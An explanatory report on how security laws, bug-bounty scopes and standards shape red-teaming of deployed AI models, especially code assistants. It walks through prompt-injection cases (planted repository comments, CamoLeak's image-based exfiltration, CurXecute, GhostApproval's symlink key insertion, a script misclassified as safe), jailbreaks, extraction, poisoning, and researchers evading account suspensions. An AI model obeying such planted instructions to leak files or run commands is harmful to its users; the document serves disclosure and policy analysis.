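# How AI security laws and industry standards affect adversarial research on deployed models

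## What adversarial research on deployed models is, and what can restrict it

Adversarial research on artificial intelligence (AI) means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an attacker would. Researchers call this work red-teaming, a term from computer security, when people inside or outside the company that owns the system play the attacker. Deployed models are AI models that a company already offers to users. Some power chatbots, and others power code assistants, which write or edit software and may read files and run commands on the user's machine. Outsiders regularly find flaws in both. A growing body of laws, standards and company rules affects who may look for these flaws, what methods they may use, and whether they may publish what they find.

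Suppose an academic who studies code assistants adds a comment to a public repository of source code. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program, but this one contains an instruction to collect the user's files and send them to a web address she controls. She downloads the repository to a test machine that holds only dummy files, opens it in a code assistant and asks for a summary of the project. The assistant reads the comment and sends the dummy files to her address. Two other companies' assistants do the same. This example is hypothetical, but SecurityWeek reported similar attacks in April 2026, in which researchers used comments and titles on the code-hosting site GitHub to hijack code agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself.

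### Testing on someone else's servers

A researcher who tests ordinary software usually has a copy of it, so she can run it offline, take it apart and repeat a test as often as she likes without asking anyone. The same is true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) for download. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests to a downloaded model 100 times, without going through a company's service.

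Most leading commercial models stay on their owners' servers and testers reach them through an account, so the company is involved in the research whether it wants to be or not. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems this causes. The terms of service bind the tester, and the company can enforce them by closing the account or going to court. By then, companies had already suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. The model may also change or disappear during a study, and when a request fails, the tester often can't tell whether the cause was a filter, the model's own refusal or the user interface. Much of this comes from informal discussions among the researchers who wrote the paper and their colleagues, so it is good evidence that researchers ran into these problems but doesn't reliably show how often.

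Code assistants fall in between. Part of the program runs on the academic's own machine, where she can watch which files it opens, but the model that follows the instructions in the comment runs elsewhere. She could switch to an open-weight model and hope that her results carry over, but she needs the accounts to show that the three commercial products leak files.

### The main attacks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a library's chatbot might be instructed never to reveal how a novel ends, but reveal the ending when a reader asks it to write a scene in which two friends argue about the last chapter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, explains why jailbreaks work. Role-play makes the model's instruction-following conflict with its safety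 training. Other jailbreaks use an encoding or a rare language that the model understands but that its safety training hardly covered, so the reader might also get the ending by asking in Scots Gaelic.

In a prompt injection, the instructions are placed inside material that the model reads, such as a web page or a code file. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter is the victim of this attack, whereas the user who jailbreaks a chatbot is the attacker. The academic's comment is a prompt injection, and she is both attacker and victim in her tests.

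Model extraction means learning a model's parameters or abilities from its answers to many queries. Say a shop's pricing model values a used bicycle at a base price, plus a fixed sum per gear, minus a fixed sum per year of age. Anyone with three well-chosen quotes can solve for all three amounts. Large language models are harder to extract, but Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others used only queries to find the width of the internal representation in commercial models and recover one of their layers, up to symmetries. A looser kind of extraction copies a model's abilities by training a second model on its answers.

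Poisoning works earlier, on the training data. If fans of a village football club fill hundreds of web pages with the claim that its mascot is a purple heron, a model later trained on those pages may repeat it. More worrying attacks plant a trigger word that changes the model's behavior, or teach a code model to suggest insecure code. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough. An outsider can hardly test this on a company's product without contaminating something other people will use, which pushes researchers to experiment on models they train themselves.

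### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

Software security has an established process for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This gives the maker time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it, and the prospect of publication encourages the maker to act quickly. How long the delay should last is disputed. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for AI. The company offers reasonable legal protection and allows publication after a grace period, and the tester stays within agreed bounds and reports through the agreed channel.

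The routine works best when the maker can reproduce the flaw and then remove it. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often allow neither.

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when *p* is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of success. They also tested Llama 2, a small model from 2023, without using a jailbreak. The model refused all 50 harmful requests in the baseline run, but when they sent each request 100 times in the same wording, it gave at least one reply to every request that contained no stock refusal phrase.

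Whether those replies count as failures depends on how they are graded. A second AI model, which scored how specific and convincing the replies were, counted only half of the 50 as failures. The gap was far wider for attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language, which succeeded 96.0% of the time by the refusal-phrase test but 2.7% by the AI grader. On one model, many of the replies counted as successful attacks only translated the question back into English. A researcher and a company can therefore both be right when the researcher reports a failure and the company says it tried the prompt and saw a refusal, or saw nothing harmful.

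The formula also has limits. VentureBeat reported how often prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, while it operated a graphical interface. Without added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached 99% after two dozen tries, so some targets must have been much harder than others. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A reported success rate is therefore hard to act on unless the report also specifies the product and the number of attempts.

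The next difficulty is repair. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent this by forcing the database to treat the text as data. David C argues that they can't do the same with a language model, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so prompt injection may never go away entirely. More recent results are more encouraging in practice. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 browser test scenarios when two extra layers of defense were on, and succeeded 3.7% of the time without them. On a broader test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%. Rates that low would deter most attackers, but they only cover a set of tests, and a company that has lowered a rate can't announce a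 fix the way it announces a new version of a program.

Some flaws in code assistants can be fixed like other software bugs, because much of an assistant is ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a plugin flaw that Anthropic and OpenAI each fixed with an update. The academic's finding probably involves both the model and the software around it. A company could stop its assistant from sending files anywhere without the user's approval, but the model would still follow instructions in strange comments.

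Her finding also affects three companies at once, which is common. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports a single weakness in six products. Attacks on the models themselves also transfer between models. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), prompt injections that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. If the academic tells one company and publishes once it has acted, she exposes the customers of the other two, but waiting for all three means she can't publish until the slowest has acted.

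She also cannot count on the companies to warn each other. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the finder has to file with each one separately, on forms that ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Sinha and colleagues give an example of the harm from not sharing reports: OpenAI patched a flaw that let outsiders extract training data, and Google later released models with the same flaw.

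### Four ways a rule can restrict the work

The most direct restriction is to forbid the testing itself. Laws against unauthorized access to computers can do this, and so can laws against circumvention, which means bypassing technical measures that control access to a protected work. The effect on researchers depends largely on whether the authorities recognize good-faith research, meaning testing to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues adopt its definition but extend it beyond security flaws, because a model that produces hate speech or dangerous advice may not have a security flaw in the original sense. The academic who tests whether a model leaks files has a stronger claim to be doing security research than a colleague who studies jailbreaks,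 because leaking files is clearly a security flaw.

Other rules leave the act lawful but make access depend on permission. The academic needs accounts with three companies, and any of them can close hers. Losing an account may also disrupt her other projects, which may need it too. For this reason, in 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, a promise that protects people who follow stated conditions. Their proposal has a legal part (no lawsuits) and a technical part (no account suspensions). The technical part may well matter more to a researcher who depends on an account.

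A rule can also lead companies to block requests that researchers need to send. Many companies run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and stop those they judge dangerous. A researcher's test prompt is often a real attack, so a classifier may stop it too. These blocks can be narrow. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code, but safeguards block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which vendors ship most programs. Anthropic says it does this because attackers use binary analysis more. The academic could therefore get the model's help with her repository, but not with a code assistant that its maker ships only as a binary.

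Finally, a rule can limit or delay publication, either explicitly, through a confidentiality clause or a waiting period, or by leaving researchers unsure what they may release. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that some researchers, lacking clear guidance, shared findings only with close contacts. Other people then can't check the results, and companies that the researcher didn't think to tell never hear of them.

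### Rules for researchers and rules for developers

Many of the rules that affect researchers do not mention them. The NIST taxonomy, for example, is voluntary guidance for people who build and run AI systems, and it has no legal force. The defenses that Vassilev and colleagues list include banning users whose intentions appear malicious, verifying identities, limiting the total number of queries and returning less detail with each answer. It is reasonable for a developer to adopt these defenses, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that some of the limits may interfere with beneficial uses. But a cap on queries would rule out an experiment with 5,000 harmful requests, and a monitoring system may treat the academic's planted comment much like a thief's.

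Laws aimed at researchers can produce visible evidence of their effects, such as charges, lawsuits or threatening letters. The effects of rules aimed at developers are harder to trace, because a researcher sees only a blocked request or a closed account and can seldom tell whether the company acted because of a law, a standard or its own judgment. Anthropic's system card mentions a compliance framework that covers California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, but that is not enough to infer that either one led to the block on binaries.

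The remedy also depends on the type of restriction. A legal exemption for good-faith research would protect the academic from prosecution or a lawsuit, but it would not reopen a closed account or get her prompt past a classifier. The companies would have to change those practices voluntarily or be required to by a rule.

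## Attack research on AI code assistants

In December 2025, after about six months of work, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI code editors under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline among the affected products. Twenty-four of the flaws have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. Several attack chains worked on every editor tested, which surprised Marzouk most. Rules that discourage outside testing would mainly prevent findings like these. How much that matters depends on what attackers could have done with the flaws and whether the companies fix them once they know.

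### How planted text becomes a command

A code assistant consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness gathers the input text, sends it to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies.

When a developer asks an assistant to run security checks on a library, a package of code that someone else wrote, the harness assembles a document for the model. The document starts with the vendor's standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may use, such as one that reads files and one that runs commands. The developer's request follows. The model might first call the file-reading tool to open the README, the file that introduces a project. The harness adds the README's contents to the end of the document and sends the whole document to the model again.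 It does the same each time the model calls for a source file, a web page or a test run. After a few dozen rounds, strangers may have written most of the document.

Vendors label the parts of this document and train their models to give the developer's request more weight than the contents of a file. But the labels are text too, and the model can't ignore all instructions in files, because a README normally contains some, such as which packages to install first. An attacker only has to write an instruction that looks as though it belongs in the file.

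A prompt injection of this kind does little harm if the assistant can only reply with text. The damage comes from the assistant's tools, so researchers spend much of their time on the harness, the software that connects the model to those tools. They study which actions need the developer's approval, what the approval box displays, and how stolen data could leave the machine.

### From insecure suggestions to hijacked assistants

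The first studies covered assistants that only completed code. Hammond Pearce and colleagues, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a careless answer would contain a well-known type of weakness. They collected 1,689 programs and found about 40% of them vulnerable, even though nobody was attacking Copilot.

*You Autocomplete Me* (2021), by Roei Schuster and colleagues, showed that an attacker could make code-completion models suggest an insecure encryption mode by adding a few specially written files to their training data. The attacker could also target a single project or developer, making the bad suggestion much more likely to appear in their files. In both studies, a programmer still had to accept the code and run it before it could cause harm.

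An attacker can target an assistant that runs commands without altering its training data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes an experiment that Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, published in July 2026. In the experiment, the attacker plants text in an open-source library's documentation, presenting a script as the project's usual security check. The script appears to run familiar checking tools but also starts a hidden malicious program, and a decoy source file makes that program look like a normal part of the project.

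The victim asks Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex to review the library, using a mode that runs commands without asking for approval when the assistant classifies them as safe. The assistant misclassifies the script as safe and runs it. Khlaaf and Milanov got this to work with three Claude models and with GPT-5.5. Their proof of concept shows that the attack is possible, whereas Pearce and colleagues measured how often Copilot's code was insecure. The choice of victim is still worrying because vendors and security teams recommend these tools for checking outside code, and doing so exposes the victim to this attack.

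### CamoLeak and CurXecute

Copilot Chat answers questions about code on GitHub's website. In June 2025 a researcher at the security company Legit Security found a way to make it leak private source code. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* explains that GitHub lets people hide comments in the description of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, and that Copilot read these comments. An attacker could put instructions in a hidden comment, and Copilot would receive them when a user asked it to explain the pull request. Copilot could open any private repository that user could open.

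Getting the data out was harder. A common method is to have the assistant display an image whose web address contains the stolen text, because the victim's browser then sends that address to the attacker's server. GitHub blocks this by loading outside images only through its own relay, Camo, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has already signed. An attacker can't get a signature for text they haven't stolen yet. The researcher obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol in advance, then had Copilot spell out the secret as a row of invisible images. The order of the requests to the attacker's server revealed the text. In the demonstration, the stolen text described an unpatched flaw in a private project.

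Legit Security rated the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 and reported it through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programs for others. GitHub had disabled all images in Copilot Chat by August 14 to fix the flaw, and OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the public disclosure to October 8. The fix stopped data from leaking through images, but GitHub acknowledges in its current bounty rules that planted text can still influence Copilot.

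NIST's *CVE-2025-59145 Detail* describes malware in a JavaScript package called color-name, but many websites mistakenly give that CVE number to CamoLeak. Legit Security's own account of CamoLeak has no CVE number.

CVE-2025-54135 is a vulnerability in the code assistant Cursor. Ofir Abu of Aim Labs, a security research team, found it and named it CurXecute. Cursor can connect to services such as the messaging platform Slack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving assistants extra tools. A settings file lists each connection and the command that starts it. Abu (2025) reports in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that Cursor wrote suggested edits to this file before the developer had accepted them, and immediately ran the command for any new entry.

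An attacker could post a message in a public Slack channel and wait for a developer's assistant to fetch it. The message led the assistant to "improve" the settings file, and the attacker's command ran on the developer's machine before the developer could click "reject". NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* describes the gap more narrowly, saying that Cursor asked for approval before changing an existing file of this sensitive type but not before creating a new one.

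Aim Labs reported the flaw on July 7, 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. Abu names version 1.3 as the fixed release, but NIST lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable, so users would be safer going by the higher number. Cursor accepted the finding, and its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, described how an attacker could combine the flaw with a separate prompt injection to run code.

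### GhostApproval and the meaning of consent

GhostApproval, a 2026 weakness that affected six assistants, shows how differently vendors can judge the same flaw. Researchers at the security company Wiz used symbolic links, a decades-old Unix feature that lets one file silently stand in for another. They built a project in which an apparent settings file was a link to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's computer. In the README, they instructed the assistant to add a line to the settings file, and that line was the attacker's key. Once the key is added, the attacker can log in without a password if the computer accepts remote logins.

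The six products failed in different ways. Windsurf wrote to the file before showing its accept and reject buttons, and Augment showed no approval box. Claude Code asked for approval, but its approval box named only the harmless settings file, even though the model had identified the real target in its written reasoning. Wiz's *GhostApproval* gives the dates.

| Product | Report to vendor (2026) | Response by publication on July 8 |
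|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | March 5 | Fixed May 27; CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google Antigravity | February 26 | Fixed May 22; CVE pending |
| Cursor | February 27 | Fixed June 5; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Augment | February 12 and 14 | Acknowledged; no fix |
| Windsurf | March 2 | Acknowledged June 23; no fix |
| Claude Code | February 14 | Rejected as "outside our threat model" |

Amazon, Google and Cursor each took about three months to fix the GhostApproval symlink flaws. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) found no sign that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack, so users of those three products got the fix before any known harm.

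Anthropic objected that the developer had agreed twice, first by trusting the folder when the session began and then by approving the edit. The second point is weak, because a person who approves a change to a settings file hasn't agreed to let a stranger log in. Wiz argues much the same. The first point is harder to dismiss, because a developer who trusts a malicious folder can be harmed in many other ways.

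Claude Code now warns about such links. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning after an internal review, on February 5, nine days before the report arrived. Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32, which is hard to reconcile with Wiz listing the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

### Who is responsible for a malicious repository

Cursor made a similar argument about a much simpler flaw, which could be exploited without prompt injection or any use of AI. On Windows, the editor looked for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project the developer had just opened. A malicious program with the right name in the project folder would run without a click or a prompt and keep running at intervals.

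The security company Mindgard reported a flaw in Cursor on December 15, 2025. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the first emails were lost because an automation at Cursor failed. HackerOne then closed the report as out of scope, but reopened it after reproducing the flaw. After that, Cursor stopped answering. Mindgard published full details on July 14, 2026.

Cursor replied the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. The company took responsibility for its silence but maintained that the finding was outside its bounty program. It argued that customers decide which repositories to open, and that those who handle suspicious ones can switch on Workspace Trust, which opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode. The flaw also affected only Windows users who opened a folder containing a malicious file with that exact name.

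Mindgard counters in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that software should never silently run code just because someone opens a folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. In August Cursor changed the program so that it no longer runs a copy of Git from the open folder. Seven months of private reports had not led to this change. The flaw was evidently worth fixing, though that doesn't prove Cursor was wrong about its bounty rules.

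Cursor had treated a related finding differently. In February 2026 it published an advisory for CVE-2026-26268, another Git-related flaw, which the security company Novee had reported and Cursor had fixed (The Hacker News, 2026). Cursor may have treated the two findings differently because Novee's attack escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment that Cursor had promised to enforce, while Mindgard's attack did not bypass any active barrier.

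In a May 2026 post about its bounty program, GitHub argued that cloning a repository (making a local copy) means choosing to trust it, as does asking an AI tool to analyze untrusted code. GitHub hosts more than 600 million repositories and can't vouch for all of them. Git also runs certain scripts automatically by design, so if every malicious repository counted as a flaw in GitHub, its staff would have to answer reports about Git working normally.

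But people use code assistants to read code they don't know yet. The developer in Khlaaf and Milanov's experiment wanted a review because the library might be unsafe. Gal Weizman of Forever Security similarly argues in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that an assistant is useless in a folder the developer has not trusted, so everyone clicks "Trust" and the prompt protects nobody.

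Weizman's team tested the web browsers built into five assistants. In Claude Desktop, Codex and Microsoft's VS Code, a single click on a local file could expose the rest of the disk, including cloud service passwords. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the developer would have trusted the folder. But Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. If both described the same weakness, the outcome depended on who read the report or how its author framed it.

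A vendor can also agree that a flaw is real and still refuse to pay for it. After Google released Antigravity in November 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the company listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues", which made them ineligible for rewards. Johann Rehberger, who had reported several such problems, suspected the release had surprised Google's security team. He described the problems and the precautions users could take in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, but left out the exploit details.

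These disputes make the public record a poor measure of how much researchers find. Speakers at the security conference Black Hat (2026) counted flaws that let attackers slip commands past an assistant's checks. Their ten reports on Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Kiro led to no CVE numbers, and their four on Claude Code led to two. Fixes are also inconsistent. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws across seven assistants that let a project's Git settings run an attacker's commands. Four had no patch when the findings were published.

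### What the bounty programs cover

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its scope defines which flaws qualify. GitHub's bug bounty excludes reports showing only that planted text can change Copilot's output. A prompt injection may qualify if it has a concrete effect, such as exposing data from another repository or taking an action without the confirmation Copilot normally requires. If a user reviews a change and accepts it, GitHub treats the result as the user's decision.

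GitHub has practical reasons for being strict, including a sharp rise in reports without a working demonstration, some of them unchecked output from AI tools. For reports filed from July 27, 2026, GitHub lowered its public rewards to fixed sums, from $250 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Researchers with a record of good findings can join an invitation-only tier that pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. Newcomers get up to four reports to establish themselves, which should be enough for someone with one solid finding but could hold back a student who is still learning what counts as a valid one.

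OpenAI runs a separate bounty for safety problems, announced in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) accepts third-party prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and cause a harmful action or a leak, but the attack must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating attacks that worked only by chance, but it also excludes some that would be dangerous at scale. For example, an injection that works one time in five does not qualify. Yet if ten developers open the same malicious project and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works on at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programs for particular harms.

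Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code, and takes jailbreak reports at a separate email address. If a Claude Code user turns on automatic acceptance of edits, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. It still welcomes reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt for running commands, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates because it is working on a broader fix. Similarly, Microsoft, which handles reports about Copilot Chat in VS Code, typically doesn't pay for types of flaws for which it is already investigating a broad fix.

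Under these rules, CamoLeak would clearly qualify today, since private data crossed from one repository to another. CurXecute is less certain to qualify, even though Cursor accepted it in 2025. In its reply to Mindgard, Cursor counted external content and MCP connections among the things customers choose to let in, and CurXecute's malicious Slack message arrives through an MCP connection. A researcher could answer that Cursor ran the command before the user could refuse. Cursor has placed Mindgard's finding outside its program, and Anthropic has rejected GhostApproval.

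Khlaaf and Milanov's attack on Codex would seem to fit OpenAI's bounty rules if it worked at least half the time. The older academic studies would earn nothing, because GitHub excludes insecure code suggestions from its bounty, and Schuster and colleagues attacked models rather than a company's live service. GitHub does invite people to email it about insecure suggestions.

The academic from the earlier example, whose planted comment made three assistants send out dummy files, would have to prove something slightly different to each company. GitHub would want evidence that data left without a required confirmation, OpenAI would want a success rate, and Anthropic would probably ask whether she had trusted the folder. She can tell all three, because Anthropic's policy expressly allows researchers to report similar flaws to other companies.

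A finding outside the scope isn't necessarily forbidden, but the researcher loses the reward and perhaps the company's attention. She may also lose some legal protection, since Anthropic's promise not to sue covers only research that follows its policy.

### The methods that carry legal risk

Most of these researchers were the only targets of their own attacks. Wiz used fake cloud credentials, Mindgard's "malicious" program was a renamed Windows calculator, and Legit Security took secrets from its own private repository. Even so, Legit Security's test sent hostile input to a live product on GitHub's servers, and anti-hacking laws and terms of service can apply to that kind of act. Under GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, anyone who takes part in its bounty program also agrees to its terms of service. Mindgard faced less legal risk because it ran Cursor on its own computer, where it used a standard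 Windows monitoring tool to record Cursor starting the planted file.

Planting content in public is riskier because strangers may run it. Help Net Security reports that the security company AIR built a plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents before being pulled. AIR later found a way to swap the code of a plugin that users had already reviewed, and it used the earlier result to argue that this could do widespread damage. A private test could not have shown as convincingly how far an untested plugin spreads. But the people running those agents had not agreed to join an experiment, and the legal risk would grow quickly if such a plugin read their files or ran commands. The CamoLeak researcher avoided this problem by using a second account to confirm that the hidden comment reached other users.

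The third exposed method is to decompile or alter the client, the part of the assistant that runs on the user's machine. Researchers at the security company Knostic changed an extension in Cursor's installed files and gained control of what its built-in browser displayed. They didn't need to bypass the check meant to detect tampering, although they had done so in earlier work. Bypassing such a check may raise a question of circumvention under copyright law, and many software licenses forbid reverse engineering. Knostic described the mechanism and the defenses but withheld the exploit code.

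Some flaws are very hard to find without reading a product's code. The Black Hat speakers discovered that Gemini CLI's filter judged a Windows command line by listing the commands in it. The list left out code hidden in another form, so the filter checked only a harmless command. Google had published Gemini CLI's source code, so anyone could see how the filter worked. With a closed product, a researcher would have to decompile the client or guess at the filter's rules by trying one attack after another.

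## US anti-hacking and copyright law, and the 2024 request for an exemption

A researcher who decompiles a code assistant, or gets past a check that guards its files, may violate Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that bans bypassing the technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 bans unauthorized access to computers. AI researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201 in the rulemaking that ended in 2024. The government refused, partly because it thought the section did not cover their most common methods.

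### The ban on circumvention and its exemptions

*Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (Library of Congress, 2024) explains that Section 1201 generally forbids bypassing technology that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Copyright law treats programs as literary works, so the ban extends to software. An access control can be a password, an encryption key or another process that grants access only with the copyright owner's authority. Avoiding or disabling it counts as circumvention, even if nobody pirates anything. Someone who buys a DVD and breaks its encryption to watch the film on a home-built player has violated the section. The copyright owner can sue for up to $2,500 per act without proving how much money it lost, and willful circumvention for profit is a crime.

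Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can lift the ban for particular uses of particular kinds of works. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The Register also considers the effect on research and on the market for the works, among other factors.

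Since 2015, one of these exemptions has covered good-faith security research. It lets a researcher bypass access controls on a device she lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the owner's permission. She has to do this solely to find or fix security flaws, in an environment designed to avoid harm, and she can't use the results in a way that helps people infringe copyright. The exemption doesn't protect her under other laws, including the CFAA. It also doesn't lift the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools, so she may take a legal risk by publishing an exploit that she is free to use.

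### What the AI researchers asked for

The security exemption already covers some AI research, such as when a researcher breaks the encryption on her own copy of a code assistant to find the security flaw that makes it leak files. It may not protect a researcher who breaks the encryption on a hiring program to find out whether it marks down applicants with foreign names, because he is studying bias.

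In 2023, AI researchers petitioned for a new exemption to close this gap. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics, the Joint Academic Researchers, supported them. The two groups' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of their meeting with the Copyright Office, contains the council's proposed wording. This wording would have allowed circumvention for "good-faith AI trustworthiness research", meaning testing an AI system for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. The council copied most of the conditions from the security exemption.

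One of those conditions would have limited the exemption's value by requiring the researcher to work on a lawfully acquired device that ran the AI system or have permission from the computer's owner. Read literally, the proposal would have protected someone who took apart an AI program on her own laptop, but would have done little for someone who tested a model on a company's servers without the company's consent.

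Yet the petitioners' main example involved a hosted service. In the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), the council's coordinator, Harley Geiger, describes a researcher who tests an AI system for discrimination. The operator notices her prompt injections and suspends her account. The terms of service allow only one account per person, but she continues by opening another with a different email address, and perhaps a different credit card and a service that changes her internet address. Geiger argued that the suspension was an access control and that the researcher had circumvented it.

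The petitioners made the same argument about limits on how many requests an account may send, filters that block prompts, and safety classifiers that block answers. They could get permission to use their everyday methods only by arguing that those methods might be illegal, which was awkward. They told the Office that if it disagreed, they would welcome a clear statement that the limits, filters, and classifiers fell outside the section.

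### The evidence of harm

The petitioners submitted an open letter, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, which stated that fear of legal liability discouraged independent researchers from doing trustworthiness research. The number of signatures shows that the concern was common, but the signers were not a random sample. The letter also doesn't show how many projects researchers had abandoned, or whether they most feared Section 1201, the CFAA or losing their accounts.

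More specific evidence came from *Masterkey*, a 2024 study of jailbreaks, which reported running only a small experiment because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. In another case, a company banned a researcher who had reported that its image generator readily produced copyrighted material. It also banned his later accounts and added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

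Both examples show real obstacles to research, but neither shows that Section 1201 caused them. The *Masterkey* researchers feared suspension, and the company's warning concerned copyright infringement, a different offense from circumvention. The petitioners cited no lawsuit or written threat under Section 1201 against an AI researcher. They argued that the Office had not required such evidence for related exemptions. That is fair, because researchers who avoid risky work never get sued for it, but it left the petitioners relying heavily on the letter.

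### The opponents and the government agencies

Much of the opposition came from the entertainment industry. David Taylor, who represented the organization that licenses DVD encryption, said at the hearing that passwords were the only traditional access control he recognized. To him, circumventing a password meant a brute-force attack, in which a program tries one password after another. Opening a second account might violate the terms of use, which Section 1201 didn't govern.

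Steven Englund, who spoke for film, music, news and video game associations, objected more to the breadth of the proposal. He argued that AI features are so widespread that an exemption for all AI systems could let people break the protection on video games or on streaming services with AI-based recommendations. He also defended rate limits and account limits, which stop one user from taking resources from others. Opponents also called the evidence a "sparse, undeveloped record", according to IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI*.

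Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group for software developers, asked whether the petitioners wanted to stop companies from blocking unknown hackers. A company can't tell a good-faith tester from a criminal if the tester hasn't contacted it first, and Reed thought that blocking such a person's card and email address was good security practice. Geiger answered that companies would remain free to suspend anyone. If a researcher got around a suspension, the exemption would protect her only from a copyright claim. That answered Reed's objection, but it also meant the exemption would have done little for researchers whose main problem was the suspension itself.

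The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the petition, writing that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs deserved the same treatment as security research and that the existing exemption might not cover it. Senator Mark Warner also urged the Copyright Office to consider extending the security exemption to research on bias and other harmful outputs.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, also supported an exemption. But in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA doubted that several of the methods on the petitioners' list counted as circumvention. It argued that this uncertainty itself burdened research, and asked the Office to grant the exemption or state explicitly that the methods were not circumvention. As a fallback, it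 suggested reading the security exemption to cover at least some trustworthiness research.

### The refusal and the partial gain

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the Register, Shira Perlmutter, whose main reason was that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. She accepted that trustworthy AI was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem.

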